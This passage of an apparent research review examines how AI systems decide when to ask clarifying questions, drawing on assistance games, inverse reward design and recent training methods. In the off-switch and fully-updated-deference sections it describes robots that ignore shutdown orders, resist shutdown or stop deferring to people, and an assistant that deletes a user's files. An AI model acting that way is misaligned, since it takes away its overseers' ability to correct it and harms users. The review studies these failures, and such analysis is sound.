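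- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and the true goal θ, and that both players receive in full
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

Only the human can see θ. The human and the robot never have conflicting interests, so the robot's only handicap is missing information. The game's definition doesn't mention teaching or asking questions, but both can raise the shared reward, so the best strategies may include them.

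The older method of *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goal from their behaviour, assuming they do the task efficiently for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that people should generally behave differently when a robot is learning from them. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

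Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. After seeing this, a robot that started with every θ equally likely would conclude only that θ is above one half, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

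The same reasoning gives a robot a motive to accept correction. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once then has an expected value of 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and blocks only the bad plan, letting the human decide has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that letting the human decide is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The proof follows the standard result that free information never has negative expected value.

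The robot has less incentive to wait for a person who makes mistakes. If the person makes the right decision with probability *r*, waiting is worth 14*r* − 5 in this example, so it is better than acting only if *r* is above about 64%. The paper gives the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers can't fix the weaker incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because a robot that is too uncertain stops being useful.

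Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might later learn. Previous studies used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, since early in training most of its guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Their algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and searches ahead with those predictions.

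| Builder | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| With the standard algorithm | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. This is good evidence that assistance games can scale, but weaker evidence about asking, because the assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so it cannot ask questions. It learns by watching the player and from the player's corrections. For example, if it builds the walls too high and the player breaks one block, it removes the others at that height.

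Watching has limits that a question would avoid. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, the shape the person wants allows only one sensible next move, placing a block at the side. The other shape allows that move or a block on top. A robot that assumes the person is building as if alone gives the side move a probability of 1 under the true goal and ½ under the other. If its initial belief in the true goal is *b*, seeing that move raises it to

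2*b*/(1 + *b*)

This is below one half whenever *b* is below one third. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build that shape whatever the person does, even though its hypotheses included the right one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes the person chose the move partly to communicate. In games of this kind, it can identify the goal after one move. A robot that could ask "which shape?" would also learn the goal, without any assumption about how people use blocks as signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, addresses the general case. It gives the first algorithms with proven efficiency for assistance games that the same two players repeat many times.

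### Treating a written reward as evidence

People often state a robot's goal by writing a reward function, but the robot can still be unsure what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats a written reward as good evidence of what the designer wants only in the situations the designer had in mind. He and Dragan's questions to car designers relied on this approach.

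In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight in, because she never thought to include a penalty for lava.

To find out which true rewards remain plausible, the robot reverses the formula that He and Dragan later borrowed. For a candidate set of weights *w*, this gives

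*P*(*w* | Alice's reward) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ)/*Z*(*w*)

Here φ is the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses when it follows Alice's reward on the training maps, β is again the designer's reliability, and *Z* corrects for how well other rewards would have done there. The training maps contain no lava, so lava's entry in φ is zero and its weight does not affect the calculation. Seeing Alice's reward therefore does not change the probability of a large penalty for lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

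A robot that maximises its average estimate of the reward can't use that knowledge, because averaging discards the spread of the estimates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample several plausible rewards and plan for the worst of them at each step. They tested it on grid maps that were 5% lava. The robot had a ready-made indicator for lava in the easier tests, but only 50 raw measurements of each square in the harder ones, where neither it nor the designer had a category for lava. It entered the lava less often than a robot that took the designer's reward literally. It did worse when that reward relied on a classifier that covered only the three familiar terrains and so could label lava as the target.

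Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, this robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected that solving this would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed a way to choose those questions.

In their main example, Alice designs an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, her reward leads the assistant to choose the right flight, a $7 nonstop, so she stops refining the reward and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design alone can't infer her preference about them, because it learns only which behaviour is best in training.

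In the active version, Alice chooses between two deliberately incomplete rewards, neither of which counts layovers. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice would buy neither flight in training, but her choice of the second reward shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

Comparing inferior options can reveal a lot. If there are five candidate rewards, learning which is best has 5 possible outcomes, while learning their complete order has 120. To pick a question, the system calculates

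expected information = *H*(answer) − average *H*(answer | true reward)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the system can't predict. The second removes the credit for questions that are unpredictable only because Alice herself would be unsure. She can either choose from a short list of rewards or set the weights of a few features, as if with sliders, while the system fixes the rest.

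Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated users on two tasks. In the first, an assistant chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the second, called Chilly World, a robot moved around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects, approaching hot ones and avoiding cold ones. The system asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured its performance in 100 new ones.

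Short lists of rewards gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the system picked the lists at random. Choosing lists for the information they would provide improved the results substantially. This advantage grew as uncertainty shrank, because a random question was then unlikely to address what was still unknown. Building each list one reward at a time was quick and worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists. Questions with just one adjustable weight also worked well.

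Even so, the method couldn't have asked Alice about lava. If a feature never appears in the training environment, the value a reward gives it doesn't affect the robot's behaviour there, so the system has nothing to show her. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing new environments, as He and Dragan later did.

Researchers are now applying the same idea to other ways of teaching robots. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a robot that can already tell which features a person's teaching has left unclear. The robot asks about those features and explains what to pay attention to, instead of telling the person to try again. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned,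 and each made the other more effective.

### When the true goal is not among the possibilities

All these systems use their own probabilities to decide whether to ask. If a system is 99% confident when it should be 90% confident, it estimates that acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9, so it acts without asking. Acting is really worth 4, so the user is 5 worse off on average than if the system had asked.

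More evidence would usually correct such an error, but not if the true goal is missing from Θ (in learning theory, a failure of realizability). Suppose the flight assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to care about price or layovers, but she actually hates flying overnight. Most nonstop flights happen to leave by day, so each of her choices is twice as likely under "layovers" as under "price". After six choices, the odds are 64 to 1 and the assistant is 98.5% confident. With the same stakes as before, even a perfect answer is no longer worth asking for. The assistant books a nonstop overnight flight, expecting a result worth about 9, and gets −50.

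In experiments, Mindermann and colleagues found that when the true reward depended on combinations of features but the system assumed that each feature counted separately, it ended up with little uncertainty and performed badly in new environments. The system can also misjudge how people's behaviour reflects their goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

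Ryan Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how such errors can undermine the off-switch argument. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and gives orders. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so it scores the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this fault takes the risky action whatever the human orders. That loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 on average, and since no other game is worth more than 2, the human can't expect a net gain. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the bad outcome as certainly good and an order to shut down gives it no information that would change that.

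Carey found that the human could again benefit on average if the programmers hard-coded the robot to obey the button. The human can order the safe action and then press the button if the robot disobeys, which has an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the point where the button takes effect, the problem returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

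A sign error can also make a system ask what the user meant and then act on the other reading. Suppose the system in the first calculation scores a wrong reading as +50 instead of −50. Acting at once on the reading it considers unlikely then has an expected score of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46, while asking first and then acting on the wrong reading scores 50 − 1 = 49. A system that asks for clarification therefore won't necessarily use the answer to do what the user wants.

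*Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI. Uncertainty may lead a system to prefer being shut down to acting at once, but the system may prefer learning more and then acting to both. Suppose people reach for the switch, and this lowers the system's confidence in its plan to 90%. The system estimates that acting at once is worth 4, while shutting down is worth 6 because people would finish the job themselves. But it estimates that staying on, asking a question and acting on the answer is worth 9, so it has a reason to resist shutdown.

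That may also be what people would want if the true goal is in the set, but if it isn't, the figure of 9 is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI whose hypotheses differ only on which colour of paperclip people like best. It asks them, learns that they prefer red, and covers the universe in red paperclips.

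Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because a system that expects to learn nothing more will average over its remaining hypotheses and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges part of the problem. Its model makes the human's decision the only source of information, and the paper says that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide.

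In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. While it could still learn, the system would act cautiously and ask permission. It should even announce that it plans to keep observing before it does so, unless observing is certain to be harmless. Russell added that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one close enough to give people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would still probably do far better than without help.

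Yudkowsky answered that a system can stop asking while still uncertain, once it has more to lose than gain by seeking more information. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects that, under any rule people currently know how to write, the average of the goals the system still considers possible at that point would be disastrous.

Russell is right that the failure comes from the prior and the model of human behaviour, and isn't an inevitable result of uncertainty. But in his 99.9% example he assumes that the substitute goal leads to nearly the same results, which is the point in dispute. Soares's example of happy-looking dolls shows that a goal can agree with almost every human judgement so far and still have a worthless optimum. Nobody has a prior over human values that is known to avoid this. Yudkowsky's objection therefore stands for a powerful system that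 could resist shutdown, and Carey's separate module is a sensible precaution for such a system. The objection matters much less for an assistant that books flights, because Alice can cancel the booking and tell the developers what they left out.

The objection also does little to weaken the case for asking, since a system with the wrong set of candidate goals still asks while it is unsure. Reserving some probability for "none of these" would partly keep it from stopping too early. If the flight assistant always kept 2% for that possibility, its confidence could never pass 98%, and at these stakes it would ask before every booking. Alice would have to answer the extra questions, and they would have to be open ones, because a choice between "price" and "layovers" gives her no way to mention the night flights.

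## The view that capable models mainly need to be trained to ask

Most of the methods described so far need special machinery to find an ambiguity, such as a list of hypotheses, an ensemble or a set of possible goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that finding it was the hard part. In a comment on Arbital's entry about ambiguous inductions, he argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on. For example, it could predict what a person would say about an unfamiliar picture and two proposed labels for it. "So the question seems to be about motivation rather than inductive capability," he wrote. His first thought was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they ask for clarification.

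In the tank parable, a reasoner that knew something about armies could guess that the photographs were meant for finding tanks, not for learning about the weather. It could also predict that the officers would call a tank under cloud a tank. A classifier trained only on labelled pictures lacks the knowledge to make either inference.

A commenter, unnamed in the preserved copy of the Arbital discussion, replied that a system can't rely on this ability while it is still using induction to learn what a "user" is or what a "user" wants. To do so, it would need to have already solved that problem every time it generalised from examples. In the next comment, also unsigned, the writer (apparently Christiano) agrees and adds that a system can use easier, earlier inferences to guide harder, later ones, but that designers would have to think a lot about how this bootstrapping works and how confident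 they are in the lowest levels.

Language models have made the reply much less of an obstacle. They learn a lot about users and what they want from ordinary text before anyone trains them to pursue a goal, so the easier inferences do come first. GPT-4 could already interview people and use their answers to predict their judgements on new cases. The worry about the lowest levels remains, because nobody has checked that a model's idea of what people want stays accurate in unfamiliar cases. Predicting what people would say also isn't always enough. The engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example would approve code with a flaw too subtle to notice, and a model that perfectly predicted the approval would still be wrong about the code.

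### What OpenAI tells its models about asking

If Christiano is right, developers mostly need to decide when a model should ask and then get it to do so. OpenAI gives its answer in its public model specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version, which listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a later wording, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's levels of authority. Stating an assumption lets the model keep working while giving the user a chance to object.

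OpenAI added more specific guidance once its models began to act as agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two principles from September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. The following month, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should identify which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about them "as appropriate".

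That is close to the value-of-information rule. But OpenAI gives no figure for how confident a model must be, and phrases like "as appropriate" leave the threshold to the model.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it has reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. It wants models to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions are silent, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This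 matters for clarification because almost all of the difficulty is in borderline cases.

Models may also fall short of the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and say that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to it. Meanwhile, the market rewards asking fewer questions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it advertised a model that delivers what the user asked for "with less back and forth". The model can show a plan at the start so that the user can correct it midway. This avoids a round of questions, but the user has to spot any wrong assumption without being asked about it.

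### Why telling a model to ask is not enough

If models lacked only the motivation to ask, an instruction to ask about ambiguous requests might be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about companies' financial tables. Of these questions, 16% are ambiguous. One, for example, asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019.

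The model never asked for clarification when the researchers told it to answer directly, and its answers scored 0.312 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. When they told it to ask first every time, it did, and its score fell to 0.177. When they let it choose, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Its requests could also be useless. In the example about the operating loss, a prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a figure that wrongly combined the two years.

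A prompt can do better if it asks the model to separate two kinds of doubt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent with a single confidence score may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is unclear. A hard task calls for care, while an unclear request calls for a question. His prompt therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step:

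- *Action confidence*, the chance that the next action makes progress, given how the agent currently understands the goal.
- *Request uncertainty*, from 0 when the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, through 0.5 when the user probably has a preference they didn't state, to 1 when critical details are missing.

Before choosing an action, the agent rates how uncertain it is about the request, and it must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher. Matsnev tested this on simulated online shopping and household chores. He made half the tasks unclear by deleting details, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request.

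He compared the method, which uses two numbers, with two prompts that use a single confidence score, one of which also shows the agent its earlier scores. He measured F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned unclear tasks with the share of unclear tasks on which it asked. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1, F1 for the household tasks was 0.68 with the two-number method, 0.50 with a single score when the agent saw its earlier scores, and 0.39 when it did not. For the shopping tasks, the figures were 0.46, 0.21 and 0.18.

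These are large improvements over weak baselines. When half the tasks are unclear, an agent that asks every time gets an F1 of 0.67. The shopping result is well below that, and on average only 49% of the decisions about whether to ask were right, which is no better than chance. The household result matches the F1 of constant asking with far fewer needless questions, and 68% of the decisions were right. Results also varied widely between models. On shopping, GLM-4.7 reached an F1 of 0.76 and GPT-5.1 only 0.15.

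No single threshold suited all the models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 on the household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88. With the same change, GPT-5.1 went from asking on 48% of unclear tasks to asking on 4%. The extra instructions also seemed to lower task completion, which across all the tests was 28.6% with the simplest prompt and 27.0% with the two-number prompt. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on the action. He concludes that developers should train the distinction into models.

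### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that language models drift towards safe, generic questions because of how developers train them. Training mainly teaches models to answer questions and gives them little guidance on when to ask one. The people or models that rate responses tend to reward fluent text, and their ratings don't capture how much a question would reduce uncertainty about the request. Deng and colleagues don't measure this effect directly, but a simple calculation shows how it could work.

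Suppose a question has two readings and users mean the likelier one 60% of the time. If the grader looks at a single reply and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing the likelier reading scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0. Asking can score above 0 only if the user replies and the grader scores the final answer.

Training may not be enough to make a model ask. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, but it never asked one in the test. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a simulated user who could reply and a reward for the quality of the final answer. It still asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat its own best attempts, so it can't reinforce asking if none of its attempts includes a question.

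### How CIGAsk rewards a question

CIGAsk, Li and colleagues' method, adds two rewards, one for asking at the right time and one for asking something useful. Training works as follows:

1. The model receives a question and some material, such as a financial table. It can think, ask the user something or answer, and it can ask up to three times.
2. A simulated user, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, knows what the question was meant to be. It replies in under 20 words, reveals only what the model asked for and pushes back on vague questions.
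3. A frozen copy of the model scores each reply by how much it raises the likelihood of the correct answer.
4. At the end, the model receives a reward for its final answer and a bonus or penalty for having asked or not.
5. The training algorithm compares five attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

The score in step 3 is the *counterfactual information gain* that gives the method its name:

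IG = log *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 50%, the gain is log 5, about 1.61. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores 0.48. A request for "more context" that leaves the probability at 10% scores zero. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, which stops one lucky question from dominating training.

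The bonus in step 4 depends on whether the people who built the dataset labelled the question ambiguous:

| Label | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

A model that never asks therefore loses 0.3 on every ambiguous question and gains nothing on the clear ones. The results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions show what each reward contributes:

| Training after the example conversations | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
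|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain, no bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus, no information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The model asks for clarification mostly because of the bonus. The information reward mainly makes those requests more useful, raising the average score on the questions where the model asked from 0.700 to 0.768.

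The model still asks too much. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, as in the dataset as a whole, about six in ten of its requests for clarification are about questions that were already clear. The same method worked much better on another small model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones. At the same 16% rate, about one in six of its requests would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues report a single training run for each figure, so it is hard to know how much of this difference is luck.

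Training also depends on the simulated user answering questions accurately. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a simulated user based on a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained system asked about only 46% of the ambiguous questions and its score fell to 0.677. In a check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply matched its intended question only once. When asked which period it meant, it answered fiscal year 2019, although the intended question was about the change between two quarters. When the answers are wrong, sensible questions earn little or no reward, so the system learns to stop asking.

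### Training agents that act

Answering a question about a table has no side effects, but many agents take actions that do, such as booking flights or cancelling orders. Deng and colleagues trained a small separate model, a *clarifier*, to watch such an agent. They used τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with vague versions of the customers' requests. After each action, the clarifier sees the result and either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

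The clarifier's reward is the change in the average log-probability per word fragment that the model gives to a written statement of the customer's true goal. Not asking gives a reward of exactly zero, so a question that only adds distracting text can score lower. The simulated customer reveals information only when asked specific, relevant questions. If the customer volunteered more, the clarifier could get rewards for generic questions and learn nothing.

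The researchers trained the clarifier on 500 shop conversations and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter agent, the results averaged over the two areas were:

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
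| None, but the agent receives the full request | 18% | 0 |

The third row supports the complaint about ratings, because training the clarifier to ask questions that another model rated highly made the agent perform worse than it did with no clarifier. The bottom row shows that an agent given full information about what the customer wanted would still fail 82% of the time, so unclear requests explain few of its failures.

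Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked about one question per task. Every agent improved, though the average gain comes to fewer than three extra airline tasks out of 50 and two extra shop tasks out of 115. In a separate test, success peaked at just over 21% with a moderate limit on the number of questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose.

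Deng and colleagues reward information about the goal, which is a looser measure than CIGAsk's. If a customer hates overnight flights but the route has none, a question about them could still make the statement of the goal more likely and earn a reward. CIGAsk would give that question little or no reward, because the right answer stays the same. Deng and colleagues' clarifier also asks only after the agent has acted, which works for a failed search but is too late for the user whose desktop files are gone.

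The two teams also chose different models to score the questions. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, so that the reward reflects its own uncertainty, and report steady improvement. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy in CIGAsk. When they tried scoring with the model being trained, the share of ambiguous questions that the model asked about fell from 87% to 23%. They think that the reward shifts as the model changes, and that a frozen copy avoids this.

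Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, train a controller without any labels for ambiguity. They stopped agents at 1,036 points in a simulated environment and copied the situation. In each copy, they made the agent take a different kind of action: ask the user, look something up, make a change it could undo, or make one it couldn't. They then let the agent finish the task and calculated

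utility = success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical errors

where λ and η set the size of the penalties, and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The controller learns to predict these results and recommends the action with the highest expected utility. In effect, it learns the value of a question by trying the alternatives, so it can discover that asking was pointless even when the request was vague.

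The controller, SURE-Act, raised the environment's overall score by up to 0.0575 with a 4-billion-parameter agent. It returns control to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row, because overriding the agent too often could make things worse. The researchers tried each action only once per situation, so some of what the controller learned will reflect chance.

### Ambiguities nobody labelled

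Christiano's argument concerned cases the designers hadn't thought of, such as Soares's happy-looking doll, while CIGAsk learns from cases that somebody had already marked as ambiguous. If the people labelling the data overlooked an ambiguity and marked the question clear, CIGAsk imposes a penalty of 0.3 each time the model asks about it. The information reward is unlikely to offset this penalty, because the simulated user has only the intended question from the dataset and no missing fact to supply. The training would therefore teach a model that noticed the ambiguity not to ask about it.

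Whether a request is ambiguous can also depend on who makes it, as *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out. A request that doesn't name a year may be perfectly clear from a colleague who always works with 2019 figures but unclear from someone else. CIGAsk labels the question without regard to who is asking.

Tests that rely on labels have the same problem. Matsnev counts a shopping request as complete if he removed nothing from it. If the original request never mentioned a size, the test penalizes an agent for asking about size, although a real shopper might welcome the question. Some of the poor shopping results may therefore reflect bad labels. Matsnev recommends that future tests use ambiguities that arise naturally.

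Some evidence suggests that models trained to ask for clarification can also do so on new subjects. CIGAsk's model asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two trivia sets absent from its training, often sensibly. Given "who won oscar for best director this month", it asked which year the user meant. Deng and colleagues' clarifier was trained only on shop conversations but helped more with airline tasks. In both cases, though, the requests lacked ordinary details of a kind that people readily recognise as missing.

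Removing the labels solves only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues' controller doesn't need labels, but it needs an automatic judge that correctly identifies when a task has succeeded. If the judge counted a room full of smiling dolls as a success, the controller would learn not to ask. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. That method would have the same weakness as ClarifyGPT and similar tools, which detect no ambiguity when every sample shares the same wrong reading.

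Researchers could test Christiano's claim more directly by leaving one kind of ambiguity out of training. For example, they could remove every question with a missing date from CIGAsk's data, train the model on the remaining questions, and see whether it asks for missing dates. The trivia results can't answer this question, because the model's training included asking about missing years.

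## Can a system find the differences that matter?

Christiano's argument assumes that a model already has some representation of the difference it should ask about, and the other three views need this too. An ensemble, a generator of test cases and a set of possible goals can each reveal differences only in features they contain, so a system with no concept of a brain can't ask whether happy-looking things need one. If a system represents thousands of features, most of them won't matter to anyone, and the overseer may give up before the system asks the important question.

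### Why similar networks agree with one another

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the labels, which is called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong it can be. They built inputs from 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label. A single cut-off on one of the numbers separated the two classes, but each of the other 49 needed four cut-offs because the classes alternated in five bands.

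After training, the researchers shuffled some of the numbers between examples, which broke the link between those numbers and the labels. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even in a version with 249 of them. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple number was missing, so they could learn the complex ones.

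The same thing happened with pictures that stacked a handwritten digit and a photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the photographs.

An ensemble doesn't solve this problem. When Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks, the ensemble still ignored every complex feature.

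Asking whenever hypotheses disagree can fail when a system uses an ensemble in place of the full list of hypotheses. The KWIK enumeration algorithm would keep both the digit rule and the vehicle rule, and would ask about a picture that paired a 1 with a car. If five networks had all learned the digit rule, they would agree about that picture, so the system wouldn't ask. ReQueST's uncertainty score has the same weakness.

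*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the bias as a form of data compression. The preferred rule is the one with the shortest total description, counting the rule and the corrections for labels it gets wrong. The preferred feature therefore depends on the amount of training data. Suppose a brightness rule takes 100 bits to write down and mislabels 5% of the pictures, while a tank rule takes 1,000 bits and makes no mistakes. Corrections add about 0.29 bits per picture to the brightness rule's description, so the brightness rule has the shorter total until there are about 3,100 pictures. In the original parable, the brightness rule makes no mistakes in training, so its description would always be shorter.

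Language models have the bias too. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds it in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its remedy is to train a small model briefly, identify the examples it is slow to learn, and repeat or rephrase them in the main training data. This improved generalisation, but the method works only if some examples are hard to learn, and none of the army's examples were.

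### The limits of forcing hypotheses apart

DivDis is designed to reduce simplicity bias by training its hypotheses to give independent answers on unlabelled inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), examined it alongside D-BAT, a similar method that trains a second network to disagree with the first on unlabelled inputs.

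The results depended on how often the wrong rule agreed with the right one on those inputs. D-BAT works best when they never agree, as when every new picture shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. DivDis works best when they agree half the time. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Engineers can't measure this rate exactly unless they already know the right rule, though Benoit and colleagues suggest that an estimate could guide the choice of method.

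The choice of network mattered nearly as much. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, and a network's score on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, was a poor predictor of which would work. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data, even when the training data stayed the same. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a more elaborate one. With another, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet18 scored 77.0%.

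On the bird photographs, adding hypotheses did not help DivDis with its second-best network, which got 49.4% of the hardest group right with two hypotheses and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large, diverse set of hypotheses can be useless. For example, suppose there are four new pictures and the right answers are YYYY. The seven hypotheses NNNN, YYNN, NNYY, YNYN, NYNY, YNNY and NYYN are very diverse, since no two agree on more than two pictures. But none of them gets more than two pictures right, which is no better than guessing.

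So diversity has to come with some bias towards sensible rules. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training networks to be dissimilar worked better than ordinary ensembles for larger image classifiers, but comparable training did not appear to help language models.

These findings weaken the view that a system should construct unfamiliar cases, because a test case is only as useful as the rival hypotheses it is meant to separate. They give some support to the view that capable models mainly need to be trained to ask for clarification. A network's pretraining made a large difference to the results, unlike the number of hypotheses, which had almost no effect.

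### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

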